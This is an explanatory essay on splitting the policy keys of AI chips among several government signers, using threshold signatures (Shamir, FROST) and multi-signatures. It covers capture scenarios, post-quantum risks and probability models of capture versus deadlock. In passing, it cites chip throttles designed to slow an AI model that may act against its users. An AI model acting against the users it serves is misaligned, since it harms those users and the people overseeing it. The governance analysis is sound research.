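# Threshold signing and two-person rules for AI chip policy keys

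## Why the holder of an AI chip's policy key matters

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which data centres train and run AI models. Several research groups have proposed chips that would enforce rules on their own use, such as a cap on how much computing one training run may consume. A policy update could change those rules after the chips had left the factory. The update would be a digitally signed file, and a chip would accept it only if the signature came from the right cryptographic key, called the policy key. Whoever holds that key would decide what every chip of that design may do.

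One way to make such a key less dangerous is to split it. In a threshold signature scheme, several parties each hold a share of the key, and a minimum number of them must take part to produce a valid signature. This resembles the older two-person rule, under which nobody can perform a sensitive act without a second authorised person. For AI chips, the signers might be ministries, a court and a parliament, in the hope that no single faction could control enough of them to produce a signature. Whether this works depends partly on cryptography, but more on how those institutions behave under pressure.

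### Signed updates and the vendor's key

A digital signature scheme has three procedures. The first generates two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The second uses the private key to produce a signature s, a short string of data, for a message m. The third takes the public key, m and s, and returns "valid" only if s was made with the matching private key for exactly that m, so changing one character of the message makes the check fail. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public key or produce a valid signature without the private key.

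This arrangement suits devices that strangers can take apart, because a device that checks signatures stores only the public key, which can't be used to sign. A device that checks a password has to store data that would be useful to a thief.

Makers of phones, routers and server chips protect their firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware, in roughly this way. At the factory, the maker writes the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, into memory that nobody can rewrite. When a new firmware file arrives, the device checks the file's signature against the stored key and installs the file only if the check succeeds. Many devices repeat the check at every start. Many also keep a version counter that only goes up, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old, correctly signed version with a known security flaw.

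A successful check shows only that the holder of the private key signed these exact bytes, so an unlawful update will also pass if the holder signs it.

Today the chip's vendor is normally the only signer. It designed the hardware, writes the firmware, has to fix security holes quickly, and puts the public key into the silicon. As long as updates mostly contain bug fixes, few customers have reason to want a say in them. That changes once the signed file contains rules about who may run which computations. A government that can compel or even just pressure that one company could then gain control of the whole key.

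### Chips with changeable rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, describes the most relevant proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a separate guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. It can therefore sign statements about the chip's work, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. If its firmware includes a ruleset, it can also stop work that breaks the rules. Tampering with the enclosure triggers a circuit that wipes the secret keys and, in a stricter variant, blows microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep that circuit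 separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Permission to run could also expire. The guarantee processor would have to install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and would block the chip if none came. Expiry is meant to stop owners from avoiding security fixes and new rules by ignoring updates, but it also lets the holder of the policy key stop a chip by withholding updates for three months. Because the interval is programmable, an earlier update could have shortened it to a week.

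Other designs put the rule into a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip performs operations only if it has a licence to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, includes a version that scatters some 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block checks the signature on a licence against public keys in read-only memory. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so the whole set would use less than one percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

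Even proponents of these controls acknowledge that they could be misused. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use carelessly designed controls to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global regime would have "significant potential for abuse", and their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule. This protects countries from each other, but it does much less for people whose own government signs on their behalf. It does nothing where the rules are purely national, and Petrie and colleagues also suggest simpler versions of the technology for domestic regulation. Splitting the key inside a country is an attempt to protect people in both cases.

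### What capture would look like

Capture here means that one person or faction gains the power to issue policy updates for its own ends. It could take quite different forms, as two invented cases illustrate.

A president's inner circle that controlled the policy key in an election year could sign an update that slows the chips serving the main opposition party, two newspapers and a hostile regional government. Slowing a chip needs little new hardware. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, another common data-centre chip, running pieces of language-model work. Cutting a shared memory cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed at which the chip processed prompts by 80 percent, so a day's work would take five days. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond reduced the speed at which the chip generated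 answers by as much. The mechanism added fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a second.

Ma and Forzani want these throttles to slow down an AI model that may be acting against its users, and their design does not include the list of political targets. They specify that any trigger from outside the chip must pass a cryptographic check. That check would keep out intruders, but it would not stop the president's circle, which holds the key in this case.

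In the other case, the chips enforce a sensible safety rule, a ceiling on the size of training runs, and the head of a security service has captured the key and issues an update that exempts a single data centre. Every rival still obeys the ceiling, while the exempt faction trains a model that no one else in the country can match. This abuse is probably harder to notice than the first, because nobody's chips slow down and no customer has a broken service to complain about. It may also be more valuable, since an exemption is worth more when the rule is stricter for everyone else.

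### Issuing a rule and blocking one

Split signing power is usually written as k of n, meaning that any k of n named signers can approve an update. Any n−k+1 signers can form a blocking coalition, because if they refuse to sign, only k−1 signers remain. The number of signers needed to issue an update and the number needed to block one always add up to n+1, so for a fixed n, requiring one more signer to issue an update reduces the number needed to block it by one.

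The example throughout is a country with five signers: three executive agencies (for trade, defence and energy, say), a panel of judges, and an office of the legislature.

| Rule | Signers needed to issue | Signers needed to block | Can the three agencies issue alone? | Can the court panel and legislative office block together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | yes | no |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | yes | no |
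| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | no | yes |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | no | yes |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a president who can dismiss the heads of the three signing agencies can issue any update without asking the judges or the legislature. This is common control, in which one superior can direct, dismiss or threaten several signers at once, and counting the signers does not reveal it. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the president would also need the court panel or the legislative office, but any two obedient agencies could block every update the president disliked. The probability of capture under each rule depends heavily on how independent the signers are of one another.

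A blocking coalition's power depends on what the chips do when no update comes. If rules stay in force until an update replaces them, the security chief with the exempt data centre needs enough signers to issue an update only once. After that, a blocking coalition is enough to prevent repeal. If permission to run expires, the exemption can lapse too, but the same coalition can threaten to stop every chip in the country, including those that hospitals rely on, by refusing to sign renewals. Designers could reduce this threat with a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of permitted computing that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. A proposal that specifies k and n but not expiry therefore only partly describes who holds power over the chips.

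### Law and products in December 2026

No publicly known AI chip takes its rules from a quorum drawn from several branches of government. Ansari lists on-chip metering, including the guarantee processor, among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the chips into use. Ma and Forzani likewise note that the enforcement mechanisms in the literature are still largely policy proposals.

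American legislators are working on a narrower problem, the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, as would location pings, which are signals that let a verifier judge roughly where a chip is.

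Opinions differ on whether the pings are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review).

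The bill's most likely route into law is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, lawmakers were considering three chip-security bills for the Senate's version, including the Chip Security Act, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

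The requirement Rehman quotes concerns the location of chips abroad, so it would not give federal officials a key to the rules on chips in the United States. Under that requirement, Commerce decides after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. If a later law made those four departments the signers of policy updates, all four signers would be under common control, because the department heads answer to the president.

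On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It infers location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

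In a company blog post in August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected kill switches, which would let someone else disable a chip remotely, because they would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), did not mention them in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, but he wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". If Nvidia's chips ever had changeable rules and the company remained the only signer, a policy update would need one government order and one company's signature.

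## What threshold cryptography proves and what it assumes

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number, such as a key, among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while k−1 of them learn nothing about it. The idea needs only school algebra, such as the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line.

### Splitting a number among three people

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three signers should be able to recover it. Whoever splits it picks a random slope, say 3, and takes the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Signer 1 receives f(1) = 10. Signer 2 receives f(2) = 13, which leaves 2, and signer 3 receives f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

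Signers 1 and 2 recover the secret by following the line back to x = 0. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The secret is therefore 10 − 3 = 7.

Signer 1 alone has only one point on the line. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives a line through that point. A secret of 0 needs slope 10, a secret of 1 needs slope 9, and so on. Because the slope is random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely. This guarantee doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so faster computers and new mathematics can't weaken it.

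A larger k needs a curve with more coefficients, such as a parabola for a 3-of-5 rule or a cubic for a 4-of-5 rule. Real systems use a prime of about 76 digits instead of the prime 11.

Recovering a policy key from its shares is a bad idea because the shares have to be combined on one computer, and whoever controls that computer then has the whole key.

### Signing without assembling the key

The signers can avoid this because the recovery step is also a weighted sum. When signers 1 and 2 take part, signer 1's weight is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, and signer 2's is 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which equals 10 modulo 11. Applying these weights to their shares, 10 and 2, gives 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40, which equals 7 modulo 11. Because the weights depend only on who takes part, each signer can apply their own weight privately.

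Suppose the signers need to multiply the secret, 7, by a public number, 4, modulo 11. Signer 1 computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Signer 2 computes 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, which also leaves 3. The remainders add up to 6, the same as 4 × 7 = 28 modulo 11, and neither signer has seen the 7.

This leaks signer 1's share, because anyone who sees that signer's answer and knows the two public multipliers can divide them out. Each signer therefore has to hide the answer behind a fresh random number, and Schnorr signatures, a widely used family, already include one. In a Schnorr scheme the private key is a number s and the public key is s·G, where G is a fixed public element of a group in which multiplying by a number is easy but undoing it is infeasible. To sign, the key's owner picks a random number r, publishes R = r·G, hashes R, the public key and the message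 into a number c (the challenge), and computes z = r + c·s. The signature is the pair (R, z). A device accepts it if z·G equals R plus c times the public key. Signers can split the work of computing z because it uses s only in multiplication and addition.

FROST does this in two rounds of messages. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the protocol. It is RFC 9591, an informational document of the Internet Research Task Force, not an internet standard. A session runs as follows.

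1. A coordinator, the computer that manages the session, picks at least k signers. Each of them generates two random numbers for this session only, called nonces, and sends the coordinator each nonce multiplied by G. These products are commitments, which fix the nonces without revealing them.
2. The coordinator sends every chosen signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks that its own entry is there.
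3. Each signer hashes the message, the list and the public key into a "binding factor", multiplies the second nonce by it and adds the first. The result is the signer's mask.
4. Each signer works out the challenge c, returns mask + weight × share × c, and deletes the nonces.
5. The coordinator adds up the answers to get z and combines the commitments to get R. It should then check the signature before publishing it.

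In the small example, where arithmetic is modulo 11, suppose the masks are 5 and 9 and the challenge is 4. Signer 1 returns 5 + 3 = 8 and signer 2 returns 9 + 3 = 12, or 1, so z = 8 + 1 = 9. Someone who held the whole key, 7, and used the nonce 5 + 9 = 14, or 3, would compute 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is also 9. A chip that can check ordinary Ed25519 signatures, a common type of Schnorr signature, can check FROST's output without modification.

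The binding factor prevents a forgery that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr. An attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine honest signers' answers on approved messages into a signature on a message they had never approved. The binding factor ties each answer to one message and one group of signers. Nonces need equal care because a signer who reuses them gives others equations they can use to calculate its share.

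Connolly and colleagues leave the choice of coordinator and signers to whoever deploys the protocol. For a policy key, that choice is political. A coordinator can't forge a signature, but under a 3-of-5 rule a coordinator in the trade ministry could invite the same three agencies every time, so the court panel and the legislative office might never see a draft.

### Corrupt signers and signers who refuse

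The security claim for FROST is that an adversary who controls fewer than k signers cannot produce a valid signature on a message the honest signers have not agreed to sign. The proofs assume that nobody can compute s from s·G, and they treat the hash function's outputs as random.

Threshold signing gives no protection against k corrupt signers, who can sign any message they like. They can also pool their shares once to compute the key itself. Any one of them can then sign alone, even years later, and the signatures will look the same as legitimate ones. Because they would still have the key after being dismissed, the only remedy is to retire it, which means changing what the chips accept.

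Signers can also refuse to sign. Connolly and colleagues write that FROST "does not provide robustness", meaning that a session fails unless every signer chosen for it completes it honestly. If a signer sends a malformed answer, the coordinator can identify the sender because each share has its own public counterpart. FROST cannot identify a signer who doesn't reply, so applications have to detect that themselves. The coordinator can then start again with other signers, which works until the signers who refuse are numerous enough to block every session.

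The specification treats refusal to sign as a denial-of-service attack and suggests removing the misbehaving participant from future sessions. That is sensible for a company's servers, but with a policy key, the silent participant may be a judge exercising the veto that the split exists to provide. A rule that automatically dropped unresponsive signers would let the rest of the government remove the court by calling its refusal a technical fault.

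### Creating the shares and refreshing them

The simple way to create the shares is to have a trusted dealer generate the key, split it, hand out the shares and promise to delete the original. A dealer who keeps a copy can sign alone, which defeats any later protection of the shares, and nobody can detect the copy from the signatures.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each signer draws a private random line and sends every signer, including itself, that line's value at the recipient's number. Each recipient adds up what arrives. Three signers could arrive at the shares from the earlier example like this, again modulo 11:

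| Line | Value for signer 1 | Value for signer 2 | Value for signer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer 1's: 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Signer 2's: 9 + 2x | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Signer 3's: 5 + 7x | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Total (the share) | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the secret is 7, but signer 1 knows only the 4 and cannot learn the 9 or the 5. Each signer also publishes commitments to the two numbers that define its line, and recipients check the values they receive against these commitments to catch a signer who sends inconsistent values. The same commitments add up to the public key, 7·G, which goes into the chips. FROST works with either method, but its specification describes only the dealer's in detail.

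A thief might steal one share this year and another in three years. Refreshing the shares between the two thefts defeats this attack. The signers jointly pick a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, and add its values to their shares. Modulo 11, the additions are 4, 8 and 1, so the shares become 3, 10 and 6, while the secret stays at 7 and the chips are unaffected. A thief who combined signer 1's old share (10) with signer 2's new one (also 10, by coincidence) would compute 2 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 120, which is 10 modulo 11 instead of 7.

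Refreshing the shares protects the key only if the signers delete their old shares and a thief never gets k shares from the same period. The first condition is awkward for a government because officials change often. If three officials under a 3-of-5 rule kept copies of their shares from the same period, they could rebuild the key after leaving office, however often their successors had refreshed the shares. Keeping each share inside an HSM, which signs without revealing it, makes copying much harder.

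Cryptographers call an attacker who compromises different signers over time "mobile". *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks designers to discuss how their schemes could recover from such an attacker, for instance by resharing the secret after leaks, but doesn't require a recovery mechanism. It also notes that resharing may itself need a quorum's agreement, so a blocking coalition could stop both new rules and the resharing that keeps the key safe.

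### One joint signature or several separate ones

In a multi-signature scheme, each signer has a complete key of their own, so no key is split using Shamir's method. The chip stores the list of public keys, checks each signature separately and counts how many listed signers have approved.

| | Threshold signature | Multi-signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | one public key | the signers' public keys, or a fingerprint of the list, and the number k |
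| What the chip checks | one signature | k signatures from k different listed signers |
| What a published update reveals | at least k shares took part | which signers approved |
| Replacing a signer | the others reshare, and chips stay as they are | every chip needs a new list |
| Raising k from 3 to 4 | the signers reshare and must destroy the old shares | chips with the new rule reject three signatures |
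| Creating keys | a dealer or a joint protocol | each signer alone |

Threshold signatures save space and work with verifying devices that can't be changed, but neither advantage matters much for AI chips. An ML-DSA signature, the main post-quantum type, takes about 3.3 kilobytes at its middle security level, so three separate signatures take about ten kilobytes. That will not slow down a data-centre processor that installs a rule every few months.

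The more important difference between multi-signatures and threshold signatures is what the public can see. If a policy update slows an opposition party's chips, a multi-signature shows which institutions approved it, provided someone publishes the file. A threshold signature shows only that enough institutions approved it, so each can deny having done so. This anonymity does not protect signers from retaliation by the president if FROST's coordinator works for the president, because the coordinator knows who took part.

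Separate signatures are also better for replacing signers, though less convenient. With a threshold key, a new judge can take over a share without any change to the chips, which is an advantage when millions are in use. But k signers acting together could also secretly reshare the key among their allies. With separate signatures, that change would have to appear in an update that every chip owner receives. *Part II* of the flexHEG study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) requires approval from "a sufficient number of pre-specified stakeholders" for each update and allows different types of update to need different approvers. A chip that sees separate signatures can directly apply a rule such as "the court panel plus any two agencies". A plain threshold key treats all shares alike, although designers can approximate such a rule with extra shares or nested splits.

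Separate signatures look like the better default for a policy key. The case for a threshold key is strongest when chips already in the field can check only one signature.

### NIST's programme and post-quantum signatures

Splitting the key protects neither method from a large enough quantum computer, which could compute a Schnorr private key from the chip's public key without any of the shares. Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that cryptographers believe such a computer can't solve efficiently.

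The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first report on standardising threshold schemes in 2019, a roadmap in 2020 and draft notes on threshold Schnorr signatures in 2022. It issued its first formal call for schemes in January 2026. The call is meant to gather reference material, and a later report may recommend further steps, so a government can't yet buy a NIST-standardised threshold signer.

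Brandão and Peralta require that signatures from a threshold version of a NIST scheme pass the existing, unmodified verification check. Designers must prove their schemes secure against signers who deviate from the protocol, and must at least argue that they withstand an attacker who chooses which signers to corrupt while the protocol is running. Key secrecy is always critical, but designers may give up availability, the ability to keep producing signatures when someone sabotages the process, if the intended use doesn't depend on it. Chips whose permission to run expires every three months do depend on availability, because they need new signatures to keep running.

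By October, teams had submitted 60 preview write-ups in three rounds, according to NIST's list. They include FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) and two entries for hash-based signatures (Haystack and TALH). Teams will next submit full packages with open-source code and measurements, but NIST has yet to confirm the deadlines.

ML-DSA is much harder to split than Schnorr. It is a lattice scheme whose security depends on keeping certain numbers small, but Shamir's weights can be as large as the modulus. (Signer 2's weight above was 10, the largest value possible.) An ML-DSA signer also has to discard any signing attempt that would reveal something about the key, and signers in a group have to make that check without showing one another the values involved.

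One older approach masks the large weights with random noise. It works for any threshold, but its signatures are about 17 kilobytes, five times the normal size, and a standard verifier rejects them. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that no earlier scheme combined standard signatures with practical success rates for thresholds from 9 to 32. That gap might matter to a treaty body with twenty signers, though not to a country with five.

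*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a scheme for any number of parties whose signatures pass the standard check. One version relies on a secure hardware enclave and needs one round of messages at signing time. The other spreads the work across the signers in two rounds, but its guarantee assumes an honest majority. Three colluding agencies out of five would break that assumption even under a 4-of-5 rule, so the guarantee would not hold for a country that chose 4 of 5 to protect against such collusion.

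Kao and Chang also prove a limit on all of these schemes that reveal the sum of the signers' nonces. At ML-DSA's middle security level, an attacker can recover the key after about 2³⁰ signatures, a little over a billion. A key that signs one national update each quarter will never reach that number, but one that signs a separate weekly licence for each of ten million chips would pass it in about two years. A design based on individual licences therefore needs a different scheme or regular key changes, even if all its signers are honest.

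Separate ML-DSA signatures avoid all of this, because each signer uses the standard algorithm as it is.

### When the algorithm in the silicon fails

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had independently found flaws in cryptography that parts of the internet rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

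Neither company has said whether the findings concern signatures. If a flaw of this kind did affect the signature scheme in a policy chip, an attacker could compute the private key from the public key without obtaining any of the shares. Splitting the key would not prevent this attack, and the flaw would have been present since the chip left the factory.

The silicon could use a post-quantum algorithm such as ML-DSA instead, but on 16 November Anthropic had shared lattice results that bear on ML-DSA itself, separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement. They include a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices, the kind ML-DSA uses, far faster than expected when the structures are very large. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the lattice standards use structures of size 256 to 1,024, much too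 small for the result to apply, and advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, more than anyone will ever perform. The group still expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic called itself "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run, as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports.

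In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a less established post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. A threshold version of HAWK was among the autumn submissions to NIST. That version is no stronger than HAWK itself, however well a team splits the key.

Fixing a single algorithm in a chip for life would therefore be rash. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support, hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems whose schemes can be replaced quickly. According to Otto, the National Security Agency stressed in its 2 December advisory that replaceability matters as much as strength, and told operators to triage equipment they cannot patch. A chip with one permanent public key would fall into that category from the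 start.

Replacing the chips themselves would be slow. Designers would first have to release a new generation, and Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch.

A replacement path therefore has to be built into the chip at the factory. The maker could store fingerprints of several public keys that use different algorithms, with one active and the rest in reserve. The chip could require two signatures of different types on every update, so that an attacker would have to break both. An update could also install new signature-checking code together with a new key. Multi-signatures are another option because different signers can use different algorithms, so a flaw in one algorithm would expose only some of the approvals.

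Timing is the hard part of the last method. A chip trusts a new key because the old key has signed it. Once attackers can forge the old signature, they can send replacement keys too, and the chip can't distinguish them from the government's. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that in federal systems, new roots of trust have to exist before anyone can issue certificates under them, and that the full list of steps takes months to years. A reserve key eases the problem if it uses a different algorithm and the chip requires its signature for the switch.

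The path also creates a new way to capture control, because whoever can install a new policy key can install one that a single person holds. Petrie and Aarne explicitly allow updates to change the rules for accepting later updates, so under a 3-of-5 rule, the three agencies could use one update to change the rule to 1-of-1. Requiring four or five signers for key changes would prevent that, but one or two signers could then refuse a change and leave every chip in the country on a broken algorithm. Spare keys chosen at the factory are probably the better compromise, because a quorum could activate them quickly but couldn't create new ones. The holders of the spares would need to be as independent as the original signers.

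### What the proofs take as given

In a security proof, a signer is corrupt if the adversary controls them, and the cryptographer starts by assuming a maximum number of corrupt signers. Brandão and Peralta ask designers to describe what breaks if the real number is higher. Designers cannot tell a government whether to count its energy minister as corrupt, because that depends on who appointed the minister, who can dismiss them and what they stand to lose.

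Threshold cryptography also doesn't show whether a signer acted willingly. A key share works the same way whether its holder approves of the rule, has taken a bribe or is protecting a family member from a threat. FROST leaves it to the surrounding software to decide which messages a signer should accept, so a signer who can't read the file being signed, or whose screen shows a different one, still contributes a valid signature share.

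Common control most directly threatens the assumption that signers are independent. The proof for a 3-of-5 key assumes at most two signers are corrupt, but a president who can dismiss the heads of three signing agencies already controls three signers.

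## How signing rules trade capture against deadlock

A security proof assumes a given number of corrupt signers. To choose a signing rule, a government has to estimate how likely each number of corrupt signers is and how often the rule would block an update the country needs. A small probability model can show how much both estimates depend on who controls the signers.

The signers are again three executive agencies, a court panel and a legislative office. Each signer has a 0.1 chance of "falling" in each four-year presidential term, meaning that someone who wants to misuse the policy key gains full control of that signer. Each signer also has a 0.1 chance of refusing any useful update, perhaps because of a disagreement or a broken HSM. Both figures are invented, and the model treats falling and refusing as unrelated.

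If each of five signers has an independent 0.1 probability of being captured, the probability that exactly three are captured is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, since there are ten ways to choose three signers from five. The probability is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045 for exactly four and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 for all five. A 3-of-5 key is therefore captured with probability 0.00856, about a twelfth of the risk with a single signer. Three refusals block an update, so if each signer also has an independent 0.1 probability of refusing, the probability of deadlock is 0.00856 too.

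### One president, three agencies

Now suppose one president controls the three agencies, so that they fall together with probability 0.1 and refuse together with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Capture per term, independent signers | Capture per term, common control | Useful update blocked, common control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.08146 | 0.109 | 0.019 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00856 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00046 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
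| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.271 |

Under 3 of 5, a captor controls the key exactly when they capture the president, which has probability 0.1, so splitting the key five ways protects against capture no better than a single key. Under 4 of 5, the captor also needs at least one of the other two signers, so the probability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. That is much lower than for a single key but about forty times the figure for independent signers.

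Even partial presidential control over the agencies can make capture more likely. Suppose a president attempts capture with probability 0.1, and each agency head then obeys with probability 0.5. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attempt succeeds if all three obey (0.125), if two obey and the court or legislature has also fallen (0.375 × 0.19 = 0.07125), or if one obeys and both the court and legislature have fallen (0.375 × 0.01 = 0.00375). These add up to 0.2, so the chance of capture is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each agency falls in 5 percent of terms, half as often as in the independent case, but capture is more than twice as likely because the agencies tend to fall in the same term.

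Job security for agency heads therefore matters a lot in this model, and American law now protects it less. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove members of independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling exempts Federal Reserve governors, as World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026) reports. A body such as the Federal Trade Commission would now be a fourth agency under the president rather than an outside signer.

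The same problem could arise between countries. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider giving each state several votes on chip rules, held by separate representatives. They expect that states would want to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

### Rules that name branches

A signing rule can require particular signers as well as a number of signatures. An access structure is the full list of groups that can issue an update. Adding a signer to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient, so designers need to list only the groups that would become insufficient if any member were removed. A 3-of-5 rule has ten such groups. An "all-branch" rule, which requires the court panel, the legislative office and any one of three agencies, has three.

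When the agencies are under common control, capturing an all-branch key requires capturing all three branches, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But all three branches must also agree to each useful update, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1 percent of useful updates fail.

A 5-of-5 rule gives the same two figures but blocks more updates when equipment fails. If the agencies' refusals are independent, because each has its own HSM that can fail, the all-branch rule blocks 1 − 0.999 × 0.9² = 19.1 percent of updates, while 5 of 5 blocks 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41.0 percent. The all-branch rule also becomes easier to capture if the agencies can be captured independently, because an attacker needs only one of the three. The probability of capturing at least one is 0.271, which raises the chance of capturing the whole scheme to 0.00271.

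A looser "two-branch" rule would accept signatures from any two of the three branches. Its chance of capture is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and its chance of deadlock is the same. With the same signers under the same president, a 3-of-5 rule has a 0.1 chance of each. The two-branch rule's political drawback is that the court and the legislature could together rewrite the rules for AI chips over the executive's objection.

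Five signers allow 7,579 different rules of this kind, excluding the two trivial ones that accept everything or nothing. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) studies such rules for login credentials, which an owner can lose and an attacker can steal. It proves that for any two rules that aren't equivalent, each succeeds in some situation where the other fails. Choosing the best rule therefore requires an estimate of how likely each credential is to fail. The two-branch rule beats 3 of 5 here because, in the model, the agencies act together.

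### When branches act as one

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for an actor who must agree before a policy can change. In his theory, policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences diverge. Suppose the current ceiling on training runs is 100 units, and the ideal ceilings for the president, legislature and court are 160, 140 and 120. All three prefer any ceiling between 100 and 140 to the current one, so an update can pass. If the court's ideal is 90 instead, it will reject every increase, and the other two will reject every cut.

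A veto player who always wants the same thing as another adds neither protection nor deadlock, so three obedient agencies count as one signer. The theory needs adjusting for chips whose permission to run expires. A veto there does not preserve the current policy, so a court that wants to keep the present ceiling has to keep signing.

Whole branches can also merge in this way. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" that American branches check each other mainly when different parties control them. One party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. If party loyalty means the presidency and the legislative office are captured together, their bloc holds four of the five signatures, and the chance of capturing a 4-of-5 key rises from 0.019 to 0.1. The chance under the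 two-branch rule also rises to 0.1. Under the all-branch rule, it rises from 0.001 to 0.01 because only the court remains separate, or to 0.1 if the same party controls the court too.

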